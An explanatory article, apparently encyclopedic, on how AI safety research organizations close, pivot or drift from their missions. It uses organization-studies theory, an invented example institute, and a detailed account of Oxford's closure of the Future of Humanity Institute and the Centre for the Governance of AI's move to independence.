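# Closures, pivots and mission drift in AI safety research organizations

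## What counts as a closure, a pivot or mission drift?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Universities, charities, companies and governments have all set up organizations to do it. Some have closed, including the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university shut down in 2024. Others now do quite different work from what they began with, and critics have accused a few, of which OpenAI is the best known, of giving up the purpose their founders announced. People in the field use the terms for these events loosely, and often call a change a "pivot" if they approve of it or "drift" if they resigned over it, without arguing for that judgment.

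### Mission and agenda

An organization's mission is the final outcome it exists to bring about, and its agenda is the research or other activity it pursues to that end. For example, an organization whose mission is to prevent catastrophes caused by AI might have an agenda of proving theorems about how an ideal reasoner would behave. It could drop that agenda and still care just as much about preventing catastrophes. The mission can also change while the agenda stays the same, which is harder to see. A team may run the same experiments as before even though their real use is now to improve a product.

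Management scholars often treat an organization's purpose and its methods as one thing. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines a mission as both why an organization should exist and how it should act. That definition is reasonable for an airline, but it makes every new method a research group adopts look like a new purpose.

Many organizations have more than one mission. *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a reply to Grimes and colleagues, distinguishes organizations with a single mission from those that keep several missions in separate units and those that try to fuse them into one. Fused missions make drift hard to judge. In the paper's example, a nanotechnology start-up that shifts effort into basic science may be drifting away from commerce or investing in better products later on. Which one an observer sees depends on how they think science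 and commerce fit together. An AI company that promises both profit and safety raises the same difficulty.

### Three kinds of event

A closure occurs when an organization stops operating, whether its leaders choose this or a host, funder or owner imposes it. A charity whose staff have all left has closed even if it is still registered. Stinchcombe, in *Social structure and organizations* (2000, first published in 1965), defines an organization as a stable set of social relations that people create deliberately to keep accomplishing a specific purpose. He counts a political party as an organization, but not the committee that runs one candidate's campaign. By the same reasoning, a two-year research project that stops after two years does not count as a closure.

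A pivot is a deliberate and announced change of agenda or method that is meant to serve the same mission.

Mission drift is a change in what an organization actually pursues, away from its stated purpose, without an open decision to change that purpose. Grimes and colleagues instead define drift by perception, as a break that outsiders notice between what an organization does and what they took it to be. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues object that earlier scholars thought of drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect, and that a definition that includes deliberate acts blurs the line between drift and ordinary strategic change. The objection seems right, at least for research organizations. If drift depended on outsiders' perception, an organization could end it through publicity alone, and an institute that nobody watches could not drift at all. Some people in the organization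 may still intend the change. A director may want it and keep quiet, so the definition depends on whether there was an open decision, not on private intentions.

An organization can also change its mission openly, with a vote and a new charter, which is neither a pivot nor drift. The change may still betray donors who gave to the old purpose, but the organization has not left anyone to discover it on their own.

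### A test of three questions

1. Did the mission change, or only the agenda?
2. Did the organization announce the change and give its reasons?
3. Who gained from it?

A mission statement is poor evidence of whether an organization's mission has changed, since the organization can easily leave an old one on its website. Spending, hiring and the projects it turns down are better evidence. Community Impact Hub's *mission drift*, an advice page for charities in Western Australia, similarly recommends comparing programmes, services and sources of funding with the mission and identifying whatever does not fit.

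The date of an announcement matters because a reason first given after criticism has begun may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of why the change happened. According to Grimes and colleagues, for example, Facebook issued a new mission statement after intense public criticism of how it had shared its users' data.

If the people who change an organization's direction gain from the change, that is a reason to suspect mission drift but not proof of it. The standard case comes from microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Some lenders began making larger loans and so moved towards wealthier customers. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, accused several of them of "mission drift". Defenders of the lenders that had gone commercial replied that only outside capital would let these lenders reach large numbers of poor people.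 Varendh-Mansson and colleagues report that the criticism receded in response to this argument. The owners would have had a motive to make the argument whether or not it was true, so their profit doesn't show that it was false.

The Larch Institute, an invented example, is a charity whose mission is to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI. For four years, its twenty researchers have worked on mathematical theory about how such systems would reason. Then an AI company offers it $2 million a year to test the company's models for dangerous behaviour, and Larch accepts. Two years later, its mission statement is unchanged, but fifteen researchers run tests and five still do theory.

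The facts so far fit both a pivot and mission drift. The directors may have concluded that theory would arrive too late and that testing real systems was the better route to the same end, which would make this a pivot. It would be drift if staff simply moved to the work that brought in money, and Larch's real aim may now be to keep its client.

A few more facts would settle, or nearly settle, whether Larch pivoted or drifted. The case for a pivot is strong if the directors wrote a memo to staff and donors before the company's offer, explaining why they were giving up on theory. If their first explanation was a blog post written after two theorists quit, the terms of the contract matter more. The tests plausibly serve the old mission if Larch may publish whatever it finds and has once published something that embarrassed the client. If the client can veto publication and Larch has never objected,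 it is hard to see how the tests would help prevent a disaster. If the directors' pay rises with the value of the contract, the other evidence should be strong before the change is called a pivot.

The answers may also support different classifications. For example, an early memo and a veto that Larch accepted in the second year would suggest a pivot that later became drift.

### Four forms of organization

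What can happen to an organization depends a good deal on its legal form. Safety research takes place in four main ones.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University institute | The university | The university, in accounts it keeps for the institute | The university, or the faculty that houses the institute |
| Independent nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, under its board | The board |
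| Company, or a team within one | The company | The company; executives set a team's budget | Executives, for a team; the board and owners, for the company |
| Government institute | The state, usually through a ministry or agency | The state, under a budget the legislature approves | Ministers or the legislature |

The last column gives the formal answer, but the practical answer is often broader. A university institute is part of a larger host institution, which employs its staff and holds its money. Even if the institute's director raised all of that money, they can't use it to hire anyone unless the host issues the contract. So a host can slowly end an institute by not replacing people who leave, without ever deciding to close it.

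An independent nonprofit has nobody above its board, and also nobody to cover the payroll when a grant falls through. A funder has no legal power to close it, but one that supplies most of the income can get the same result by not renewing. (Some small projects sit in between. They have a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds their money and sometimes employs their people, and which is therefore a kind of host.)

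A team inside a company is easier to end than any of these because it has no legal existence of its own. An executive can dissolve it by reassigning its members, and the company may still describe safety as its purpose. A government institute can lose its agenda while keeping its staff and building, because a new minister can rename it and give the same civil servants different instructions.

### Grants and runway

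Most university institutes and nonprofits in the field depend on grants, and the terms of a grant matter nearly as much as its size. A recipient may spend unrestricted funding on any part of its mission, including rent, an accountant or a new idea. Restricted funding comes with a stated project or condition. An organization that depends on restricted grants cannot pivot freely, even if all its staff agree that it should, because it cannot spend money granted for the old agenda on the new one. The restriction also protects donors from paying for work they never wanted.

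Runway is the time an organization can operate on its reserves if no new money arrives:

runway in months = reserves ÷ net monthly spending

Net monthly spending is monthly spending minus income already promised. Say a nonprofit has $1.8 million in the bank, spends $200,000 a month, and has a donor committed to giving $50,000 a month. Its net spending is $150,000 a month, so it seems to have a runway of twelve months. But suppose $600,000 of the reserves is a restricted grant for a fellowship programme that has not started. Only $1.2 million can pay the present staff, so the runway is eight months. If the donor then withdraws, it is six. If a grantmaker takes five months to decide on an application, the directors have one month to decide whether to apply, though the twelve-month figure would have led them to think they had plenty of time.

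### Four ideas from organization studies

Sociologists studied these problems long before AI safety institutes existed, mostly in government agencies and firms. Their theories apply only roughly to a research group of twenty people, but they are useful for deciding what to examine.

Robert Merton, writing about bureaucracies in the 1940s, described *goal displacement*, in which officials who first follow a rule because it serves some end come to value it for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Philip Selznick described a more political route to a similar result in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency for regional development. The agency gained the local support it needed by sharing power with local interests, which Selznick called co-optation, and their aims became partly its own. Talking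 About Organizations' *Institutionalization*, a guide to the book, stresses that public bodies in particular do this because they need legitimacy to operate. Selznick's *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), the text of a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, warns that co-optation can compromise too many of an organization's goals. A small research organization has few rules, so Merton's mechanism would probably work through whatever it counts, such as papers, staff or citations. Selznick's would probably work through access, because an institute that needs a company's permission to study its models has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, and after some years it may no longer notice that it does.

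*Resource dependence.* Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argue that outsiders influence an organization to the extent that they control what it needs. The organization is more dependent when the resource is more important, the outsider has more discretion over it, and there are fewer alternative suppliers. One of the book's case studies is of American defence contractors, and a firm that sells weapons to one government is fairly similar to a charity that sells research to one foundation. For a small organization with a single large funder, the theory predicts that the agenda will come to match the funder's interests even without instructions, because staff know which proposals succeeded last time and write the next one accordingly. The theory also predicts that leaders will try to escape by finding other donors or earning fees, though a new source of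 fees creates a new dependence. Larch could have taken its testing contract to escape this kind of dependence.

Stinchcombe proposed that new organizations die at higher rates than old ones, a pattern known as the liability of newness. Nonprofit Quarterly, applying the idea to charities, lists his reasons: members have to learn unfamiliar roles, they do not yet trust one another, and the organization lacks stable relations with the outsiders it depends on. *Arthur Stinchcombe's "liability of newness"* (Abatecola, Cafferata and Poggesi, 2012) gives the underlying cause as a lack of learning experience. Some later studies found few deaths at the very start and a peak afterwards, which they explained as a honeymoon that lasts until the initial resources run out. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) suspect that the honeymoon is partly a product of the data, because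 researchers had mostly sampled from registers of established firms and so missed ventures that failed before registering. They used a survey that screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, and found much higher early failure than earlier work had. They also found that few founding conditions lowered the risk, whereas raising further money, setting up routines and gaining outside recognition lowered it substantially. These were businesses, and a charity with a two-year founding grant may well get the honeymoon they did not. In that case the dangerous moment is the first renewal, and what the founders built while the money lasted should matter more than how much they started with.

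*Structural inertia.* Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that the qualities that keep an organization alive also make it hard to change. Funders and clients prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires stable routines, and people used to those routines resist new ones. When an organization changes something at its core, such as its stated goals or main technology, it loses the benefit of its experience and becomes in some respects a new organization, with a new organization's risk of failing. Later versions of the theory add that one change in an organization's design tends to force others, and that the danger grows the longer the whole reorganization takes. Small organizations change more readily than large ones but are also more likely to fail while doing so. On this theory, a pivot is hazardous even when the new agenda is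 better than the old one. Grimes and colleagues think that a shift away from an organization's established image can pay off if its leaders handle the aftermath skilfully. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that studies of radical change find a greatly increased risk of failure when an organization changes its core. A count of organizations that pivoted and then closed is weak evidence for either side, because organizations in trouble have the most reason to pivot and some of them would have closed anyway.

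## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, although the institute had never managed to spend a large part of its biggest grant. The decline began in 2020, when its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. The most likely reason is that the institute had grown too large and unusual for the faculty to administer, and that its leaders had done little to keep the faculty's support. Two scandals broke after the freeze, but they probably only removed the last chance of a rescue.

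Almost all of the evidence comes from the institute's side, which limits how certain any explanation of the closure can be. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the main insider account. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter by the journalist Tom Ough, relies mostly on interviews with former staff. Ough also approached the university and Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson chose not to comment, and the university answered detailed questions with a short general statement.

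### A three-year project

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the institute in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, especially existential risks, which are events that could end the human species or permanently destroy its prospects. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small part of his gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years.

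At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it behaved much as a philosophy faculty would expect. Outside academics sat on its appointment panels, so it had to hire people whose work those academics could understand. A European Union grant paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that staff did some research mainly to pay the bills and fit in. By its own count, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007.

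The institute's agenda shifted toward AI after 2010. Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The institute wound down most of its work on enhancement, held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg calls this a pivot, which seems right because the staff made the change openly and still aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

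The book attracted donors, and the institute expanded. In 2017 it started a programme on AI governance, which later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years each. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, along with interns and visitors, and was fitting desks wherever it could. By then, most of the research team were not philosophers. Ough writes that the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it.

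### The two large grants

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, paid for much of the expansion. In March 2017 it recommended £1,620,452 in unrestricted general support. According to its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), £1 million of this would go into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. The institute was spending about £1 million a year, so its reserves could now cover about sixteen months of spending instead of about four, and it could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application.

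Open Philanthropy also recorded some doubts. Junior researchers seemed to get little attention from senior staff, and Bostrom himself had done a substantial fraction of the institute's most important work. He gave junior staff relatively little guidance, which Open Philanthropy understood as a deliberate choice about how to spend his time and did not think necessarily unreasonable. That choice may have been reasonable in an institute of a dozen people, but the grant was for growth, and a bigger institute would need someone to manage it.

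The second award, in July 2018, was for up to £13,428,434 over three years. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described it as the largest donation in the faculty's history, with £6 million committed up front and further money earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page for the award shows that the funder had committed $12,250,810 by the page's last recorded update, in January 2021, and that the remainder was "conditional on successful hiring". The committed sum was worth roughly £9.5 million at the exchange rates of those years, which left about £4 million that the institute could receive only by hiring people.

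The condition made sense for a donor who did not want to pay for staff who might never arrive. It also made part of the grant depend on whether the faculty was willing to issue contracts.

### How a freeze can close an institute that has money

According to Sandberg, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 but attributes it to the university. Neither quotes the decision or any reasons given for it. Staff negotiated occasional exceptions, but the freeze was apparently still in force when the institute closed, since no account mentions its end.

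The Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds but could not wait out a hiring freeze, because it gave most recruits contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at the university is nearly impossible, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. The institute offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired, so it had to keep hiring just to stay the same size.

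If the institute had 40 people on two-and-a-half-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, 16 contracts would expire each year. If it renewed 30% of them, about 11 people would leave each year, and under a hiring freeze it could not replace them.

| Time since the freeze | Staff left if it renews 30% of expiring contracts | Staff left if it renews none |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 29 | 24 |
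| 2 years | 18 | 8 |
| 2½ years | 12 | 0 |

These figures are invented, apart from the starting size and the renewal rate. The real institute could try to keep more people once it knew it could not replace them, but it also lost some before their contracts ended. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 to become a separate organization. Ough reports that headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022.

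Because staff numbers fell, the institute also could not draw the part of the 2018 award that depended on hiring, or spend its salary budget on vacant posts. Sandberg says that a large part of the award stayed unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires even before 2020, and then imposed the freeze. One anonymous commentator on the closure said the institute had £10 million or more in the bank in 2020, which is probably too high. The commentator seems to have inferred this from the size of the grants, but the funder had committed only about £9.5 million of the 2018 award by January 2021, and the institute had been paying dozens of salaries for two years.

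Open Philanthropy kept offering money for people the institute was not free to recruit. After the 2018 award, it recommended two further grants, totalling £1,298,023, to hire future research scholars. Its published list of grants to the institute also includes $3,121,861 for the scholars programmes in 2021. By then the freeze had stopped the programme from taking anyone new. Open Philanthropy sent another grant, of $400,000 for administration and operations, through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry dates that grant to November 2021, about a year into the freeze. Open Philanthropy seems to have understood by then that the institute lacked administrators and permission to hire them, and that more research money would not help.

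The institute relied on its administrators to negotiate each exception to the freeze, but their office was shrinking. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-time replacement who worked a fraction of her hours. That same year, the institute lost the ability to update its own website.

### From the freeze to the closure

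Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies. Ough, who has read it, describes it as gently worded but serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university, which had suffered as a result. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

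The faculty was unhappy with the institute before the letter, since it had already been blocking recruitment for most of a year. The leak may still have done damage, because anyone in the faculty who thought the institute badly run could now cite one of its own senior people.

An unnamed contributor to the discussion thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* says they were consulted when the university reviewed the institute's place in Oxford. The contributor says the review took place before the scandal over Bostrom's email, and describes the institute's relations with the faculty and university as "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

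That scandal began on 9 January 2023, when Bostrom published a message he had sent to an email list in 1996, at age 23. In it he wrote that he believed Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur to describe how most listeners would take the claim. Émile Torres, a former supporter of the movement around the institute who had become a critic, had found the message, and Bostrom had learned that it was likely to be published. He released it with an apology in which he repudiated it and said that he had first apologized within 24 hours of sending it. Torres and other critics read both the message and the new apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind the movement's ideas. Some of the institute's staff disapproved of the 2023 apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

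The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. When staff asked the university what would happen to them, it refused to discuss this with anyone but the director, according to Ough's sources. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

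In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom, who was abroad writing at the time, later told Ough that the end was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

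### The rescues that staff discussed

The institute's senior staff looked for solutions during these years. Ough lists four: Bostrom could keep control of research and hand management to a chief executive, or the institute could move to one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Physics department, or leave the university.

Appointing a chief executive would have directly addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticism, but neither Ough nor Sandberg explains why the institute never did so. Recruiting from outside would presumably have required an exception to the hiring freeze. An internal candidate would have needed the faculty's trust, and few senior people were left by 2022. Either appointment would also have left the institute inside the same faculty. Appointing a chief executive might have worked in 2018, when relations were better and the institute could hire.

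The colleges are self-governing bodies within the university, and one of them could in principle have taken over as host, but Ough reports only that staff raised the idea. The plan to join Physics got as far as discussions between the two sides. Staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged it. They may be right, but Ough reports only the suspicion, and a physics department could easily have had its own reasons to decline an institute that employed philosophers and biosecurity researchers and was already in dispute with its host.

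The faculty had less power to stop the institute from leaving Oxford than to block its other options, as the AI governance team had shown by leaving in 2021. The rest of the institute stayed because its staff valued the connection with the university. Especially in the early years, the Oxford name had persuaded people to take seriously a group that worked on human extinction and machine intelligence. Cotton-Barratt later wrote that the institute had in effect borrowed prestige from the university and returned it over time. The institute might also have had to give up money if it left.

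The Oxford name was probably worth less by 2020, since Bostrom was famous and the subject had become respectable. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine article, Ough reports that Bostrom wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. A planned departure then could have kept most of the staff together, but by 2023 there was much less left to move. A commentator found in the British company register that a new body, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, had appeared there in August 2023 with a former staff member as its director. Bostrom later listed himself as its principal researcher. So somebody was preparing a place outside Oxford for Bostrom and perhaps a few others, though not for the whole institute, before the faculty announced the non-renewals.

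The institute also asked its donor, Open Philanthropy, to propose to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence suggests that the approach was weak because the institute depended on Oxford far more than Oxford depended on Open Philanthropy. The grants were vital to the institute and a record for the faculty, but small for a university that had received £70 million from one man in 2005.

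### Faculty bureaucracy

Bostrom and Sandberg both blame the faculty's administration. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom describes "a pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy". The institute's closing statement on its website refers to "increasing administrative headwinds".

The best-known example of Oxford's bureaucracy involved one small grant. The funder had awarded it and the university had accepted it, but moving the money into the institute's account within the faculty took 308 emails, counting those read and those written. Staff began to joke about "the Oxford", a unit of administrative work equal to 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the grant, confirmed the number in the comments on Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a forum post announcing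 Sandberg's report. Flynn concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

The number of emails shows that something was badly wrong, but not whose fault it was. Nobody has published them, so an outsider cannot tell how many chased an official who had not replied and how many corrected a form the institute had filled in wrongly. This was also probably the worst case anyone remembered.

Other obstacles did more harm than a delayed small grant. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a project that forecast the course of COVID-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to predict a second wave worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed outside software engineers. The extension never happened. Sandberg adds that the institute could almost never appoint a senior researcher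 whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It also had trouble hiring people without conventional academic careers, which sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups.

All this is good evidence that the faculty was a poor host for this kind of work, but it doesn't explain the timing. Oxford was already slow in 2005, and the institute still grew from four people to forty there. A ban on recruitment also takes a deliberate decision, so something must have persuaded the faculty to go beyond its ordinary slowness. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the closure, called a department's freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual".

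### Neglect by the institute's leaders

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was a senior administrator at the institute and dealt with the faculty for four years. He thinks Bostrom's ordinary incompetence in managing that relationship probably contributed more than anything else to the closure. In the comments on Pablo's post, he wrote that the breakdown "was really not one-sided" while he was there, and that he had half-repaired relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a time. Elsewhere he wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

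Ough gives some minor examples of what annoyed the faculty. Staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook, and travelled without completing risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charge. None of these lapses would be reason enough to close an institute, but an administrator who has to chase many of them, for a group that seems to think itself above the rules, has little reason to do that group a favour when it needs one.

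By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. He worked at night, and staff rarely interrupted him. Singh knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom also wanted to protect his researchers from administration, and many of them were grateful. The arrangement worked as long as a few exceptionally devoted administrators dealt with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to the arrangement at the time. He says the institute praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed what made those hours necessary, which he says was certainly possible in the early years. Flynn, who blames Oxford for the closure, is also critical of the long hours and says they did lasting harm to colleagues' health, families and careers.

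Sandberg's testimony is the most persuasive on this point because it runs against his main argument. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and social ties to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He says it also made serious mistakes several times in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would receive a message, and he thinks it should have found friendly "translators". The third failure he lists is that it kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. Elsewhere he counts the very low priority of organizational politics among the things that made the institute what it was, so he is describing a drawback of a culture he admired.

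Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was more critical, telling Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signals that something was wrong. She said that stubbornness might be desirable in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute in a political setting.

In 2019 the staff held a brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute. Many of the entries in their shared document were some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Ough writes that the freeze shocked the institute when it came, but it cannot have surprised everyone.

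Neglect explains why the institute had so few supporters in the faculty when it needed them. The case that neglect also explains the freeze is weaker, because its main witness, Ó hÉigeartaigh, had left for a sister institute in Cambridge years earlier. He presents his view of the final outcome as a prediction from what he had seen. Cotton-Barratt was there in 2020, but his letter is known only from Ough's summary and from what former colleagues have repeated.

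### Different standards and a host that was too small

Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, gave Ough a less personal explanation: the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not much respect the institute.

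In its first two years the institute published those 40 journal papers, the kind of work the faculty valued, because it had to win academic grants. Open Philanthropy's money removed that pressure. Researchers could now write long reports or advise governments, and Sandberg describes this freedom as a great benefit. Philosophers elsewhere in the faculty would have seen a growing group that published less and less philosophy. Admirers had been circulating a list of the institute's major ideas, and one commentator on the closure said that an ordinary philosophy faculty would think it very short for nearly two decades of work. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and did more conventional academic work, outlived the Future of Humanity Institute. That fits Bowerman's explanation, but it fits the explanation from neglect equally well if the newer institute was also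 more polite.

Many university groups think little of one another's work, and this need not lead to a freeze. The difference in standards mattered more here because of the institute's size. A humanities faculty appoints a few people a year, often to permanent posts in established subjects. Bostrom joked that when its teacher of ancient philosophy retires after forty years, the faculty hires another teacher of ancient philosophy. The institute wanted to recruit a new group of scholars every year, along with biologists, computer scientists and lawyers, and each appointment went through the same small office. Sandberg says that the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring.

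Bostrom told Ough that Oxford gave its reason as a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. It told Cherwell, the student newspaper, only that it had taken a "difficult decision". It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also said that the institute had made an important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

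Lack of capacity is a plausible reason for the freeze, but a much less plausible one for the closure. In 2020 the institute was near its largest size and still growing, and a faculty office that could not keep up might well have imposed a freeze. By late 2023 the institute had been shrinking for three years and was making far fewer appointments. If the faculty had merely been overworked, it could have let the institute move to Physics or accepted Open Philanthropy's money for more administrators. Staff believed that the faculty wanted to strangle the institute, and every former member whom Ough interviewed for his article said so. Another possibility, which does not require malice, is that the faculty had stopped trusting the institute's managers and did not want responsibility for the institute at any size. Nothing either side has published settles which explanation is correct.

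A later announcement also suggests that capacity was not the whole reason. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university designed the lab to replace the institute. That is a guess, but the faculty evidently had room for a new centre on a similar subject, with different people and closer ties to traditional philosophy.

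It is hard to identify a single cause from the dates. Several former staff told Ough that relations became worse when Timpson took over as chair in 2018. In the same year, the institute received its record grant and began the scholars programme, which brought in many junior researchers on short contracts. Either a chair with stricter views or a sudden expansion would have caused trouble on its own, and Timpson has not given his account. Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of Bostrom's first recruits, told colleagues at the pub gathering they called the institute's wake that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than were needed to bring it about. He may well be right, at least about the freeze.

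### Did the scandals hasten the end?

Much of the press coverage mentioned two scandals, the 1996 email and the fraud at FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in late 2022. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The institute shared a building and several leading figures with the movement, and some institute staff had travelled to the Bahamas while Bankman-Fried was planning his donations there.

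Neither scandal can have started the decline. The hiring freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom's email became public. By June 2022, before either event, headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

It is harder to say whether Bostrom's email hastened the closure. When he asked the university, it said the email had played no part. That answer deserves some weight, because the university had investigated him and could have used an adverse finding against him. But it would probably have given the same answer even if the email had contributed, because blaming an employee it had just cleared for the loss of his colleagues' jobs would have been awkward and perhaps legally risky.

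The suspension harmed the institute, whatever anyone thought of the email. For about seven months, its director could not speak to his staff, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. Any talks about moving to Physics or a college would have been very hard to continue. The contributor who took part in the earlier review thought the affair could hardly have helped the institute win allies in Oxford. By 2023, a head of department who might have taken the institute two years earlier had an obvious reason to refuse.

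Without the scandals, the institute would probably have closed anyway, perhaps a year or two later, because its remaining contracts would have expired under the freeze. Only finding a new host or leaving Oxford entirely could have prevented that. Staff had been discussing both options without success before January 2023, so the email probably removed a small chance of survival, though it is impossible to know how small.

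## How did similar university institutes fare?

The Future of Humanity Institute shared its faculty and its largest donor with two other groups, whose histories are the closest thing to a test of why it closed. Leaving Oxford worked for the one team that tried it. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a team within the institute, left in 2021, and had 40 full-time staff by the end of 2025, about as many as the whole institute had employed at its peak. The Global Priorities Institute stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy, published in journals that philosophers respect, and survived a change of director, but it still closed fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute.

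### The team that left

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and other institutions should deal with advanced AI. It grew out of a research group formed at Yale in 2016, and its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved the work to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2017. By 2021 most people in its network worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it had less to lose by leaving Oxford than the rest of the institute.

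There are two accounts of why GovAI left Oxford. Sandberg writes that the team wanted to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. When GovAI announced the move in 2021, it said the move was prompted by a senior job for Dafoe at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university had told the team that Dafoe could not hold both that job and his Oxford post, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre unless he did. The announcement mentioned the "much lower administrative overhead" of a nonprofit only as something the team had considered earlier.

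The announcement is the earlier and more specific account, but GovAI had a reason to be polite in it, because several people who meant to work for the new organization still needed the university's approval to do so. In its review of 2021, GovAI said that leaving had given it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, both of which the faculty had frozen. The DeepMind job probably determined when the team left, and the freeze probably removed most of the reasons to look for a way to stay.

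GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 and grew quickly after that, especially from 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, it began that year with about 20 full-time staff, ended it with 30, and spent $6.07 million. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million and a staff of 40, with six more due to start in January. Applicant numbers for its three-month fellowships grew even faster, from 670 in 2023 to about 18,000 in 2025. GovAI also gives promising researchers one-year posts, much like the scholars programme that the hiring freeze had stopped at the Future of Humanity Institute. It supported 15 of these researchers in 2025.

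The early growth in applications came after GovAI had left the university but before it moved its office from the city of Oxford to London in April 2025. GovAI evidently did not need the university's name to attract applicants, at least once its subject had become popular. A team that had left the university in 2010 to work on the same questions might well have struggled.

### What independence cost

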